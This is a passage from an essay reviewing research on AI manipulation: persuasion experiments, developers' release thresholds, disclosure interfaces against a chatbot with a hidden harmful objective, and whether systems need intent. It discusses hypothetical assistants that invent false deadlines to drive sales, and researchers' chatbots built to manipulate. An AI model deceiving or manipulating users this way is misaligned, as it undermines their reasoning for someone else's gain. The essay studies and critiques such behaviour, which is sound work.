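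The size of an effect still matters once we know which techniques a system uses, because even assistant B's lie would sway a million people if it reached 50 million. A highly effective honest assistant might also be dangerous for reasons other than manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

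### What developers' rules would have to measure

Akbulut and colleagues report that several developers have begun to mention harmful manipulation or related ideas in public documents, including model cards, which describe a model at release, and model specs, which set out how it should behave. Google published some results from the Gemini tests in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most advanced models.

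Rules on AI manipulation can serve two purposes, and only one requires a threshold of effect. A rule about how a model should behave can forbid false deadlines outright, since it would be strange to allow them as long as fewer than 5 percent of users believed them. But a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know how much the model could influence people, particularly if someone instructs it to manipulate them. A model might rarely use manipulative techniques unprompted and still be very effective when told to use them.

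The Gemini results suggest that a single threshold would work poorly for such a decision. The model told to manipulate was much more effective in finance than in health, and results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a limit based on British voters might be a poor guide to the effect on Indian investors.

### Whether conversation makes influence harder to avoid

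A poster shows everyone the same argument, while a chatbot can answer each user's objections as they come up. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that this lets a system adjust its manipulation to the user in real time, and that long conversations allow it to influence her in steps too small for her to notice. Both claims are plausible but untested in their paper. The user can also ask a chatbot for a source, ask for the other side, or tell it to stop, none of which she can do with a poster.

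The evidence is mixed on how much personalization strengthens a message's effect. Akbulut and colleagues contrast a 2024 study by Matz and others, which found that AI-written messages worked significantly better when they matched the reader's psychological profile, with a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, which found only small effects of personalization. Neither result shows how hard the messages were to resist.

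Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid replies may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's speed made it harder to resist on Saghai's account, as time pressure would. The researchers also point out that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders', which counts against this explanation. This is weak evidence, since so little of either effect remained.

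The number of exchanges does not explain the AI's advantage. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed-down AI and 6.5 with the full-speed version, but the slowed-down AI was much less persuasive.

Their donation experiment comes a little closer to testing resistance, because participants kept more money if they refused. Each had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's influence was strong enough to make many people give up a small reward, but this does not show that they found it hard to refuse. A person convinced that her pound will help a child may want to give it away.

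In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that named and explained the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation and revealed the incentives behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants who saw no disclosures.

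This suggests that many people could resist the chatbot once they knew what it was doing. Their main difficulty seems to have been noticing the influence, or having a reason to distrust it, rather than resisting it. Carrella and colleagues' warnings about targeted advertisements had much less effect, but a person can accept that an advertisement targets her and still like it. She has a much better reason to change her mind when she learns that an adviser is secretly working against her.

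The figure of 78 percent also depends on how subtle the chatbot was. In interviews with 12 volunteers, Smith and colleagues found that an early version manipulated people so obviously that they often recognized the manipulation unaided and had less reason to read the disclosures. The researchers then made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The interface would probably have helped people less with a cruder chatbot, and it might have failed to expose an even subtler one.

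None of these experiments tested a relationship that lasts for months. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar AI and could leave after two exchanges. Someone who uses the same assistant every day for work and companionship would find it much harder to avoid. She might also come to trust it more, or learn its habits and get better at ignoring them. Researchers could test this by paying people to reject an assistant's advice before and after months of regular use.

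### Whether a system needs intentions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues write that manipulation "deliberately" undermines reasoning, but many people doubt that a language model deliberates or intends anything. If manipulation requires intent, perhaps only the people who build or use these systems can manipulate anyone.

Often there is such a person, as when a fraudster tells a chatbot to write messages posing as a child in distress. He uses the chatbot as a tool, and he is the manipulator. But Klenk describes a case in which nobody seems to have the relevant intention. A business runs software that tests different versions of its website and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning version contains a dark pattern. The owner wanted more sales and never thought about how the website would get them.

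Noggle's older account of manipulation as trickery does not seem to cover this case, since nobody was trying to lead customers astray. Klenk's account does, because the software selected the design for its effect on sales and not for showing customers a reason to buy. He says the owner may count as acting manipulatively, and that such a system might itself be said to function manipulatively.

Not every misleading output would then be manipulation. Suppose a third electricity assistant misreads a web page and tells a customer that the fixed tariff closes at midnight. She hurries, as she would have for assistant B. But this assistant made the claim by mistake, not because it makes people hurry, and would have said the tariff stayed open if it had read the page correctly. Even if neither assistant has intentions, assistant B would still differ from this one if training that rewarded sales had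 taught it to mention deadlines whether or not they existed.

An evaluator can test for this difference without settling whether machines have minds. She could give an assistant some offers that really end at midnight and others that don't, and see whether it mentions a deadline in both cases. She could also vary how much a sale counts in its favour. If it invents deadlines only when a sale benefits it, it is probably not misreading the offers. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe a proposed definition of intention along similar lines, on which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Assistant B might not meet even that standard, since it could have learned to invent deadlines in training without planning anything.

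Calling a system manipulative does not imply that the system is to blame. According to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, most machine ethicists and policymakers seem to hold the designers or deployers responsible for what an autonomous system does. The electricity company could not excuse itself by pointing out that nobody told assistant B to lie, because it chose to reward sales and could have checked how the assistant was making them.
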